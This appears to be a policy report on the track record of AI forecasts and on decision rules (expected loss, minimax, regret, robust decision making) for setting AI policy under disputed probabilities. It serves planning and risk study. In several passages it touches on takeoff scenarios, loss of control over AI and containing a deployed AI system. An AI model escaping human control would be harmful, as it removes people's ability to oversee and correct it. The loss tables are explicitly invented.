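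Forecasts about programming show a similar pattern. The panel's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were low, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on the test's hard problems by 2030. According to Todd, AI scored 53 percent on the test by the end of 2025. Most forecasters also expected METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

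The largest forecasting error concerns mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Its AI agents had found the solution.

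Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also pictured scores rising by a fixed number of percentage points, so that a rise from 2 to 4 percent would correspond to a later rise from 10 to 12. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the later rise would be from 10 to 20 percent, because the score doubles each time.

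The second mistake is easy to correct. The first was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and the forecasts would have looked good if the faster trend had faded. Instead, AI stayed on that trend for eighteen months, so the forecasters were too cautious over that period, but we can't infer from this how long the trend will continue.

### Benchmarks and economic effects

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate than forecasts of AI's real-world effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts that 421 people made in a survey about the year ahead. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

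| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
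| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

The revenue error is the most surprising, because this group was more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The survey contributed to the error by giving an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that it should have been about $6.4 billion, and many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, so most of the error came from failing to anticipate that revenue would grow about 4.8 times in one year. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. By Todd's account, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed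 $100 billion by July.

Revenue is an early sign of economic change, while effects on GDP and employment appear later. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This was easier to forecast than revenue, because national output and employment seldom move far from their trend within 18 months, so their success is weak evidence that they can predict those effects ten years ahead. Forecasters slightly underestimated how fast people would use AI. They expected it to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

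Forecasters also underestimated one of the dangers. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that this rating would rise from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Respondents had mostly doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expert training. They correctly thought it more likely than not that the ratings for hacking and for AI acting autonomously would rise from low to medium. For a safety regulator, underestimating the weapons risk matters more than an error of ten points on a programming test.

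### How *AI 2027* compares with events

Most forecasts give one number for one date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave dates and numbers for a whole scenario, in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, although 2027 was their most likely year for AGI rather than their median.

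| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OSWorld, August 2025 | 65% | 62% in late September |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
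| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Most of these comparisons come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the forecasters graded themselves. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65. The OSWorld result comes from *Checking in on AI-2027*, which calls it "remarkably accurate", and the revenue figures for September 2026 come from Todd.

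The 65 percent figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. The average of all 15 is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent, but seven of the 15 concern compute, so the forecasters preferred to average by category to keep compute from dominating. For coding time horizons, the grade also depends on which prediction is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

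An average can also hide a poor result on the most important item. The blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17 percent of its predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. The criticism was fair when *AI Futures Project* published its grades. By November the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, if Lifland and colleagues are right about METR's figures.

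So grading a forecast partway through the period it covers can mislead. In early 2026, a minister could have stretched the scenario's timeline to fit progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace, as the forecasters did, and concluded that the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In October, Todd put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. At that pace, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029, about three to thirteen months sooner than at 65 percent.

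In early 2025, forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the scenario's models and expected superhuman coders to arrive later than the models predicted, because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. They found the story far-fetched, but a year later they thought many of its details were "scarily close" to reality.

The errors differed by area. After a year, *AI 2027 tracker*, an outside tracker of 53 predictions, found that most capability predictions were running late but that predictions about safety, security and governance were "a different story". Its leading example is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A government that had delayed its cybersecurity work because the scenario was running at 65 percent of its predicted pace would have relied on a figure that didn't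 apply to cybersecurity.

Older scenarios have a mixed record on how people and markets respond. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before ChatGPT. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate", but Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in the essay. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI models anyone can download would fall behind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts this as the one clear miss among the essay's eight major predictions, with three on track and four unsettled. The miss weakens the essay's argument about rivalry between states, because that argument depends on a few companies controlling the best models.

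The successful scenarios are also the ones people still read. Nobody has scored all the forgotten forecasts from 2021, so a few impressive successes are poor evidence of how well scenario-writing works in general.

### The argument against extinction probabilities

People can later check all these forecasts, unlike estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

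An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no good reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents, but none of these shows how likely it is that somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the final steps towards extinction, but their argument is weaker for the earlier ones. A catastrophe would probably require AI to gain certain dangerous abilities first, and evaluators can test for those, as OpenAI did for abilities related to weapons. Good evidence about the early steps can raise or lower the estimate of the overall risk, even if nobody can give a well-founded probability for the final ones.

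AI forecasting still has no theory comparable to the one astronomers use to estimate the risk from large asteroids. Nobody has seen a large asteroid strike the Earth, but astronomers can count thousands of small impacts, work out how frequency falls as size increases, and use physics to calculate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Compute-based forecasts of AI rely on estimates of the brain's computation, which are far less certain than the physics of impacts. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will match the brain would not show whether people could control it.

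**Judgement.** The rest of a forecast is the forecaster's own opinion. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or more. The top quarter of experts gave estimates at least 100 times as high as those of the bottom quarter of superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and prizes for persuading others.

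Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks cannot be judged from a track record, though a good record can sometimes stand in for an explanation, as it does for someone who keeps calling elections correctly. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events the better forecaster gains about 0.01 points under a common scoring rule, which averages to about 0.0001 points per event overall. Scores vary by chance so much more than this that an evaluator would need around a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster was better.

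The number is that large because 99 of every 100 questions in the example are irrelevant to the difference. An evaluator who asked only about rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1 percent were the right figure, the chance of that result would be only about 5 percent. Evaluators can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. But they would still have to assume that a forecaster who is careful about rare events in general is also careful about extinction from AI, so the reference class problem remains.

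The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the best forecasters share no view of extinction risk that policymakers could adopt. Predicting no change also did well, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which hints that participants overrated small risks.

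### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think the estimates are inflated. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high guesses by imposing an infinite penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens. That incentive must be weak for extinction forecasts, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty if extinction occurred.

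The evidence on bias is less one-sided than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The 421 respondents to the 2025 survey were very worried as a group, yet they underestimated revenue, hacking scores and the danger from weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, but the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on the tournament's AI questions. People who underestimate progress don't necessarily underestimate danger, since faster progress could also bring better safety methods. Still, the superforecasters, who were more surprised by AI progress, also gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction.

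They deliberately leave possible reasons for underestimation out of their essay. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. A ban on releasing powerful models openly, for example, would certainly harm the companies and researchers who use them, and they are owed a better justification than a forecaster's hunch. This is an argument about legitimate government, so better forecasting data would not refute it.

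### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a government that ignores a forecast still acts as if some forecast were true. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought compares such a government to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not, because experts find that outcome credible too. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same problem when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their newsletter pointed out that nobody can be confident a policy would increase the risk if the risk can't be estimated.

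They could drop that claim and argue only from the burden of proof. But deciding who bears the burden also means judging which mistake is worse. Favouring freedom makes sense when a mistaken permission can be corrected later, but much less sense when the mistake would be permanent.

A decision may not need a precise probability. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk of extinction exceeds 0.1 percent. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the risk above that level, so the eightfold gap between them does not affect the choice. If the measure were worthwhile only above 1 percent, the choice would depend on which estimate one accepted. Rough estimates can therefore support cheap precautions more easily than expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about extreme stakes also applies here. If one treats extinction as an almost infinite loss, any probability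 above zero justifies any policy, so the size of the estimate no longer matters.

Disagreement also does not show that the risk is low. Ord's argument for a broad distribution of dates applies equally to estimates of extinction risk. Giving equal weight to the AI experts' median of 3 percent and the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent produces about 1.7 percent. Giving the superforecasters nine times as much weight still produces 0.64 percent. A government would have to be almost certain that the experts are wrong to reach a negligible number, and the forecasting record does not justify that certainty.

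Combining forecasters' opinions does not create new evidence, however, and if most forecasters share a bias, the combined forecast will have it too. An estimate that the chance of extinction is somewhere between almost nothing and 12 percent is reason enough not to ignore the subject, but it is too imprecise to enter as 3 percent in a cost-benefit calculation whose result would change at 0.3 percent.

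### Does the argument apply to capability forecasts?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend their objection to forecasts of AI milestones. Benchmark scores and revenue figures come out every year, so forecasters have past cases to draw on and can build a track record. They do think that questions about milestones are often too narrow to be useful. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they accepted this at face value, they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. But the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which does not show whether AI can do a job.

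AI forecasts about the next year or so have been accurate enough to inform policy. A regulator deciding which tests to prepare can tolerate errors of ten or twenty points on a benchmark, and because the errors have mostly been underestimates of progress, it can allow for them by preparing early.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are harder to assess because, as with extinction estimates, there are no earlier cases to learn from and forecasters cannot build a track record before the event. Their accuracy on easier questions does not help much either. In the survey of 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in predicting benchmark results as people who expected it later.

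People can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean, and no number of correct benchmark forecasts will settle that disagreement. Lifland and Erdil, for example, differ less over how fast scores will rise than over how well those scores indicate the distance to human-level AI.

Timelines are easier to check than extinction estimates because some of them can be tested fairly soon. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9 percent. That question will test whether forecasters can predict eight years ahead, long before anyone can score a forecast for 2100.

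### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what happens. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Investors who expect human-level AI soon pay for more chips and researchers, which may speed its arrival, while officials who expect it soon may introduce regulation that delays it.

Moore's law is the best-documented example of a forecast that was accurate partly because so many people organised their work around it. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry then used that rate as the baseline for its shared plans, and firms invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do so. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A shared AI timeline could similarly help safety researchers, regulators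 and builders of power plants plan for the same years.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast for 2027 together with a call for an industry-wide pause in frontier development. If governments agreed to a pause and the predicted events did not happen, critics would probably count the forecast as a failure, even though it described what would happen without a pause. Some AI forecasts may therefore look wrong because policies prevented what they predicted, and others may look right because they attracted investment that helped make them come true.

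### Who gains from a forecast?

Company leaders who predict powerful AI within a couple of years are often raising money to build it. Still, Todd found that their forecasts over the last 18 months were only slightly too early. Assuming that whatever they predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. Their record is better than that of most independent forecasters, which suggests that officials should adjust these forecasts for optimism rather than discard them. However, progress was unusually fast during this period, and the leaders' forecasts might have been much less accurate in a slower one.

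Investment is not an independent check on AI forecasts, because companies spend heavily when their leaders expect powerful AI and then point to the spending as a sign that it is coming. Sarma and colleagues add that a company may also spend to keep a competitor from getting there first, whatever it believes about the date. Traders in small prediction markets may also have motives unrelated to their beliefs, since someone with shares in an AI company could gain more from moving the market's predicted date than they would lose on the bet.

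AI companies can also have conflicts of interest in the tests behind the forecasts. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score. Meta entered a public ranking with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was specially tuned and different from the one it released. Predicting a benchmark score partly means predicting how hard companies will work to raise it.

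People who warn about AI also have interests. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that stating a high probability of doom has become a way for people to show they belong to the AI safety community. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* graded their own predictions, and Todd, who graded everyone's predictions, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. They all disclosed their numbers so that others can check them, but few outsiders have. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to test the influential models. They disclose that their own review has an unusual conflict of interest because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised.

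### Which signals are robust?

Sarma and colleagues also rank the signals people use to judge where AI is heading. They rate each signal by how consistent and independent it is, rather than by how well it predicts a date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | AI needs compute, but compute alone does not guarantee ability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together, as in a bubble |
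| Forecast dates moving earlier across several methods | High | Definitions differ, and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | A new design or a new way of testing AI could break the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a long way |
| Forecasts of GDP and jobs | Low | Experts from different fields do not agree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

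Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. Compute deserves its high rating because outsiders can count chips and measure the power data centres draw. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, too long for the growth to be a temporary fashion.

The other two high ratings look generous. Spending is easy to measure, but it is less independent as evidence than the rating implies, because spending and company forecasts influence each other. Surveys, crowd forecasts and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but the forecasters behind them share many of the same influences. The movement has also been less steady than "robust" suggests, since some leading forecasters switched to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026.

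The ranking is also roughly the reverse of a policymaker's priorities. Chips are the easiest item to count, but a forecast of their number is the least useful to a labour ministry planning its workload. A forecast of how many jobs AI will replace would be the most useful, and it ranks last. A government can use the growth of compute to decide how many evaluators to hire and how much electricity to plan for, but not to predict whether or when mass unemployment will come.

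## How can a decision be made when the probabilities are disputed?

Governments have to set AI policy even when the forecasts they most need are unreliable. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing under uncertainty, which differ mainly in how much they rely on probabilities. Two ministers who accept the same facts can choose different policies because they follow different rules.

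### Three rules and one table of losses

Suppose a government is considering three possible futures. In the first, progress is slow, and AI remains a useful tool but far less capable than people for decades. In the second, AI keeps improving at about its recent pace. In the third, a takeoff, AI automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people.

The government also has three policies to choose from. It could wait, build capacity, or immediately impose strict limits on the most capable systems. Building capacity means hiring evaluators, drafting emergency powers and agreeing on triggers, which are the observable conditions that would start a review or bring limits into force.

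The losses in the table are invented and in arbitrary units. They include both the harm AI does and the benefits people miss because of the policy.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Takeoff | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 26 | 100 | 80 |
| Build capacity with triggers | 5 | 10 | 50 | 15.5 | 50 | 30 |
| Strict early limits | 40 | 25 | 20 | 31.5 | 40 | 40 |

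Strict limits lead to a loss of 40 under slow progress because patients and businesses go without useful products for almost no gain in safety. Waiting leads to a loss of 100 in a takeoff because the government has no staff, law or plan when it needs them.

The most common rule is to minimise the expected loss, which is the average of the losses weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the government's advisers give slow progress a probability of 0.5, continued progress 0.3 and takeoff 0.2. The expected loss from building capacity is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 15.5. Waiting has an expected loss of 26 and strict limits 31.5, so the government should build capacity.

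Some philosophers would maximize expected value even when the evidence does not settle the probabilities. John Broome, cited in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), advises governments dealing with climate change to make the best estimates they can and keep to expected value. But a policy can be the best choice on one estimate and a terrible choice on another that fits the evidence equally well. For example, a minister who thought an AI takeoff almost impossible would wait, and would be badly unprepared if that estimate were wrong.

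A minister who distrusts all the probabilities can ignore them and minimise the worst loss. The worst loss is 100 for waiting, 50 for building capacity and 40 for strict limits, so this minister would choose strict limits.

Another rule that needs no probabilities is to minimise the maximum regret. Regret is the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. In a takeoff, the best result is a loss of 20, so waiting has a regret of 80 and building capacity a regret of 30. Under slow progress, the best result is a loss of 0, so strict limits have a regret of 40. Building capacity has the smallest maximum regret, at 30.

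The two rules give different results because even the best policy loses 20 units in a takeoff. A minister who minimises the worst loss counts those 20 units against every policy, while one who minimises regret counts only the loss that a better choice would have prevented.

### How much disagreement can a policy survive?

A government can also keep the probabilities and ask how far they would have to move before it changed its mind. To simplify the calculation, suppose only slow progress and takeoff are possible, and call the probability of takeoff p. The expected losses are:

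- Wait: 100p
- Build capacity: 5 + 45p
- Strict limits: 40 − 20p

Waiting is best if p is below about 9 percent, and strict limits are best if p is above about 54 percent. In between, the government should build capacity. A forecaster who gives takeoff a 10 percent chance should therefore recommend the same policy as one who gives it a 50 percent chance.

This also makes it less important to decide how much weight each expert deserves. Changing the weights on the two forecasters in the earlier example moved their combined estimate between 14 and 41 percent. If they had been forecasting takeoff, building capacity would be the best choice anywhere in that range. The more sceptical forecaster, who gives a 5 percent chance, would still prefer to wait, because waiting has an expected loss of 5 and building capacity has one of 7.25. That difference is small, so the sceptic would give up little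 by agreeing to build capacity.

If continued progress is also possible, with its probability fixed at 30 percent, building capacity is the best option when the probability of takeoff is anywhere between about 1 and 45 percent.

### What is better information worth?

If the government knew the future in advance, it would wait under slow progress, build capacity under continued progress and impose strict limits before a takeoff. With the advisers' probabilities, its expected loss would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 7. Without that knowledge, the lowest expected loss is 15.5. The difference of 8.5 is the value of perfect information, the most the government should pay for any forecast.

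Real forecasts are worth less. Suppose a study could reveal only whether a takeoff was coming. The government would impose strict limits if one was coming and build capacity otherwise, and its expected loss would fall by 6 rather than 8.5. If the study warned of 80 percent of takeoffs and gave a false alarm in 10 percent of the other futures, the expected loss would fall by only 2.6.

Information has no value for a decision that it cannot change. In the example with two futures, officials would build capacity whether the chance of takeoff was 20 percent or 40 percent, so they should not pay anyone to find out which figure is right. A study that could move the estimate from 10 percent to 5 percent might be worth buying, because at 5 percent the best policy would be to wait.

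### Robust decision making

Real problems have far more than three possible futures, too many to list in a table. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for such problems. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts produce a forecast and officials then look for the best policy under it. Officials who don't accept the forecast end up arguing about it instead of the policy, while accepting it may lead them to choose a policy that fails if the forecast is wrong.

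Robust decision making starts with the policy instead:

1. Officials and other people with a stake in the decision agree on their goals, list the main uncertainties and propose a policy, often the existing plan.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how the policy performs in each simulated future.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
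4. Officials revise the policy to deal with those conditions, test the new version, and decide whether the improvement is worth the extra cost or difficulty.

They repeat these steps until they settle on a robust policy, which does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is not the best in any of them. The model only has to show what would follow from each set of assumptions, not predict which future will happen.

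Lempert and colleagues used the method to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan called for using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency would carry out its projects. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 percent above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

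Three of the six uncertain factors explained most of the failures, and they caused trouble only in combination. Rain and snowfall had to decrease by at least 10 percent, the amount of water seeping into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. The agency could therefore concentrate on preparing for that combination instead of trying to settle every argument about the climate.

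The analysts then tested a version of the plan that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap became too large. The number of failures fell from about 120 to about 30. Recycling more and storing surplus water for dry years reduced it to 25, and the agency chose this version. A larger package would have prevented almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

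Most of the improvement came from checking and revising the plan, which cost little to begin. Lempert and colleagues report that the agency won support for the new plan even from customers who doubted climate change. These customers could see that the old plan was fragile without accepting a climate forecast.

A review every five years may be enough for a water system, but AI changes too fast for that. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons would double about 17 times between reviews.

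Testing many assumptions can also show that a policy's apparent cost depends on just one of them. In 2007 the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others. With almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

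### Applications to AI

Analysts have rarely applied these methods to AI. One of the few computer-based examples concerns self-driving cars. These are far from human-level AI, but governments must also weigh the harm of acting too early against the harm of acting too late. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared rules that would allow the cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than human drivers, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

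RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares allowing autonomous cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Allowing them early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures tested. In one example, putting cars 10 percent safer than human drivers on sale in 2020 saved 1.1 million lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saved 580,000.

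A policy that wins in all 500 futures may still not be robust, because the futures may leave out something important. Kalra acknowledged that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry and lead to the most deaths, and thought the best rule probably lay somewhere between the extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company. The result also does not carry over directly to human-level AI, because a regulator can take unsafe cars off the road after a few crashes but may not be able to reverse the worst failures of a far more capable system.

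*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the regret rule to advanced AI. In Gan's model, a regulator chooses a fixed division of an AI company's compute among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The regulator doesn't know how safety research works, so Gan considers 13 possibilities and looks for the division that keeps the probability of catastrophe as close as possible, in the worst case, to what a fully informed regulator could have achieved.

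In ten of the 13 cases, not knowing how safety research works raises the probability of catastrophe by no more than 0.15 percentage points at the model's main budget. In the other three, safety research also makes AI more capable, and the increase reaches 5.9 points in one version of the model. If the regulator knew in advance whether safety research had this side effect, the largest regret would fall from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it. In this model, a government that could fund only one study should investigate the side effect.

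A robust policy can still be dangerous. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the company goes at full speed. The best fixed division under the same budget still leaves about a 58 percent chance when the company can later switch its research compute to customers.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use the principles of robust decision making without a computer simulation. They collected 28 crisis scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and listed 65 abilities a government might need in response. They had time to rate only 13 of them.

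Mengesha and colleagues compared five ways of setting priorities, from choosing whatever helps in the most scenarios to preparing only for the worst ones. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities likely to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing an AI system already in use, the highest share.

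If the rankings remain similar when outside experts rate all 65 abilities, governments could start preparing before ministers agree on how much risk to accept. The evidence is thin for now because the researchers rated the abilities themselves and scored each one at most twice. They say they hold the ranking "lightly".

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, calls for testing AI policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. One obstacle is that nobody has a suitable model of how a licensing law would change what AI companies build. Hydrologists, by comparison, know a good deal about how rain reaches an aquifer.

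### The power of extreme futures

Worst-case rules make the policy depend on the most extreme future on the list. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth future to the invented table, in which a hostile state takes the lead in AI. In this future, waiting loses 30, building capacity loses 40 and strict limits lose 120. The worst losses are now 100 for waiting, 50 for building capacity and 120 for strict limits. A minister who minimises the worst loss would therefore switch from strict limits to building capacity, even if the new future had a one in a million chance of happening.

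An adviser can therefore get almost any policy rejected by imagining a bad enough outcome for it. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar objection to rules that use a range of probability estimates but judge each policy only by the most pessimistic one, because the moderate estimates then have no influence.

Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that officials should consider only plausible futures, and that avoiding the worst outcome makes sense when it would be permanent. Both points are reasonable, but excluding a future as implausible requires a rough judgement of its probability, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

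A different weakness of minimising regret is that the result can depend on a policy nobody wants. Suppose someone adds a total ban on AI development to the original table, with losses of 90 under slow progress, 80 under continued progress and 5 in a takeoff. The lowest loss in a takeoff falls from 20 to 5, so the largest regret from building capacity rises to 45. The largest regret from strict limits remains 40, so strict limits become the recommended policy even though the ban is a poor choice. Officials who use the rule should include only policies they would seriously consider.

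### Hidden probabilities

Analysts can bring probabilities back into robust decision making through their choice of futures. Suppose officials call a policy acceptable in any future where it loses no more than 25. In the original table, each policy is acceptable in two of the three futures. Now suppose an analyst splits takeoff into two futures, one led by a single company and one led by several, with the same losses in both. Strict limits are now acceptable in three of the four futures, while each of the other policies is still acceptable in only two. Strict limits look more robust, although the analyst has only described the same possibilities in more detail.

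Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. They acknowledge that their own choice of scenarios also acts as a hidden set of weights.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider avoiding the problem by counting probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence does not support any single estimate, there may be no correct one, so counting estimates is not the same as giving each a probability of being correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this argument will convince. The argument also does not help analysts who count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

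Counting every policy that a probability estimate makes acceptable, rather than only the one it ranks best, can keep similar policies from splitting the vote. Suppose each probability estimate is a voter, and 60 percent favour combining a carbon tax with subsidies while 40 percent favour the tax alone. If officials offer two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax alone would win with 40 percent. If voters can instead approve every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one combined version will also approve the other, and the tax alone will not win merely because the combined policy came in two versions.

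Lempert and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which officials find the conditions under which a policy fails and then ask what they would need to believe to prefer a different one. In the example with two futures, the answers are the 9 and 54 percent thresholds. People who dispute the exact probability of takeoff may still agree that it lies between those figures. But if their estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, they still have to argue about the probability.

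### Disputed losses

People also disagree about the losses, so two ministers who agree on every probability can still prefer different policies. If every loss in the takeoff column were four times as large, the expected loss would be 43.5 from strict limits and 45.5 from building capacity, making strict limits the best policy. Strict limits would also be best if their loss under slow progress were 5 rather than 40, as someone who expects few benefits from AI might believe.

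The broad agreement on building capacity also depends on how well the triggers would work. Suppose that only slow progress and takeoff are possible, and that building capacity loses 80 in a takeoff instead of 50, perhaps because officials hesitate. It is then the best policy only if the probability of takeoff is between about 20 and 37 percent. If it loses more than 90, it is not the best policy at any probability.

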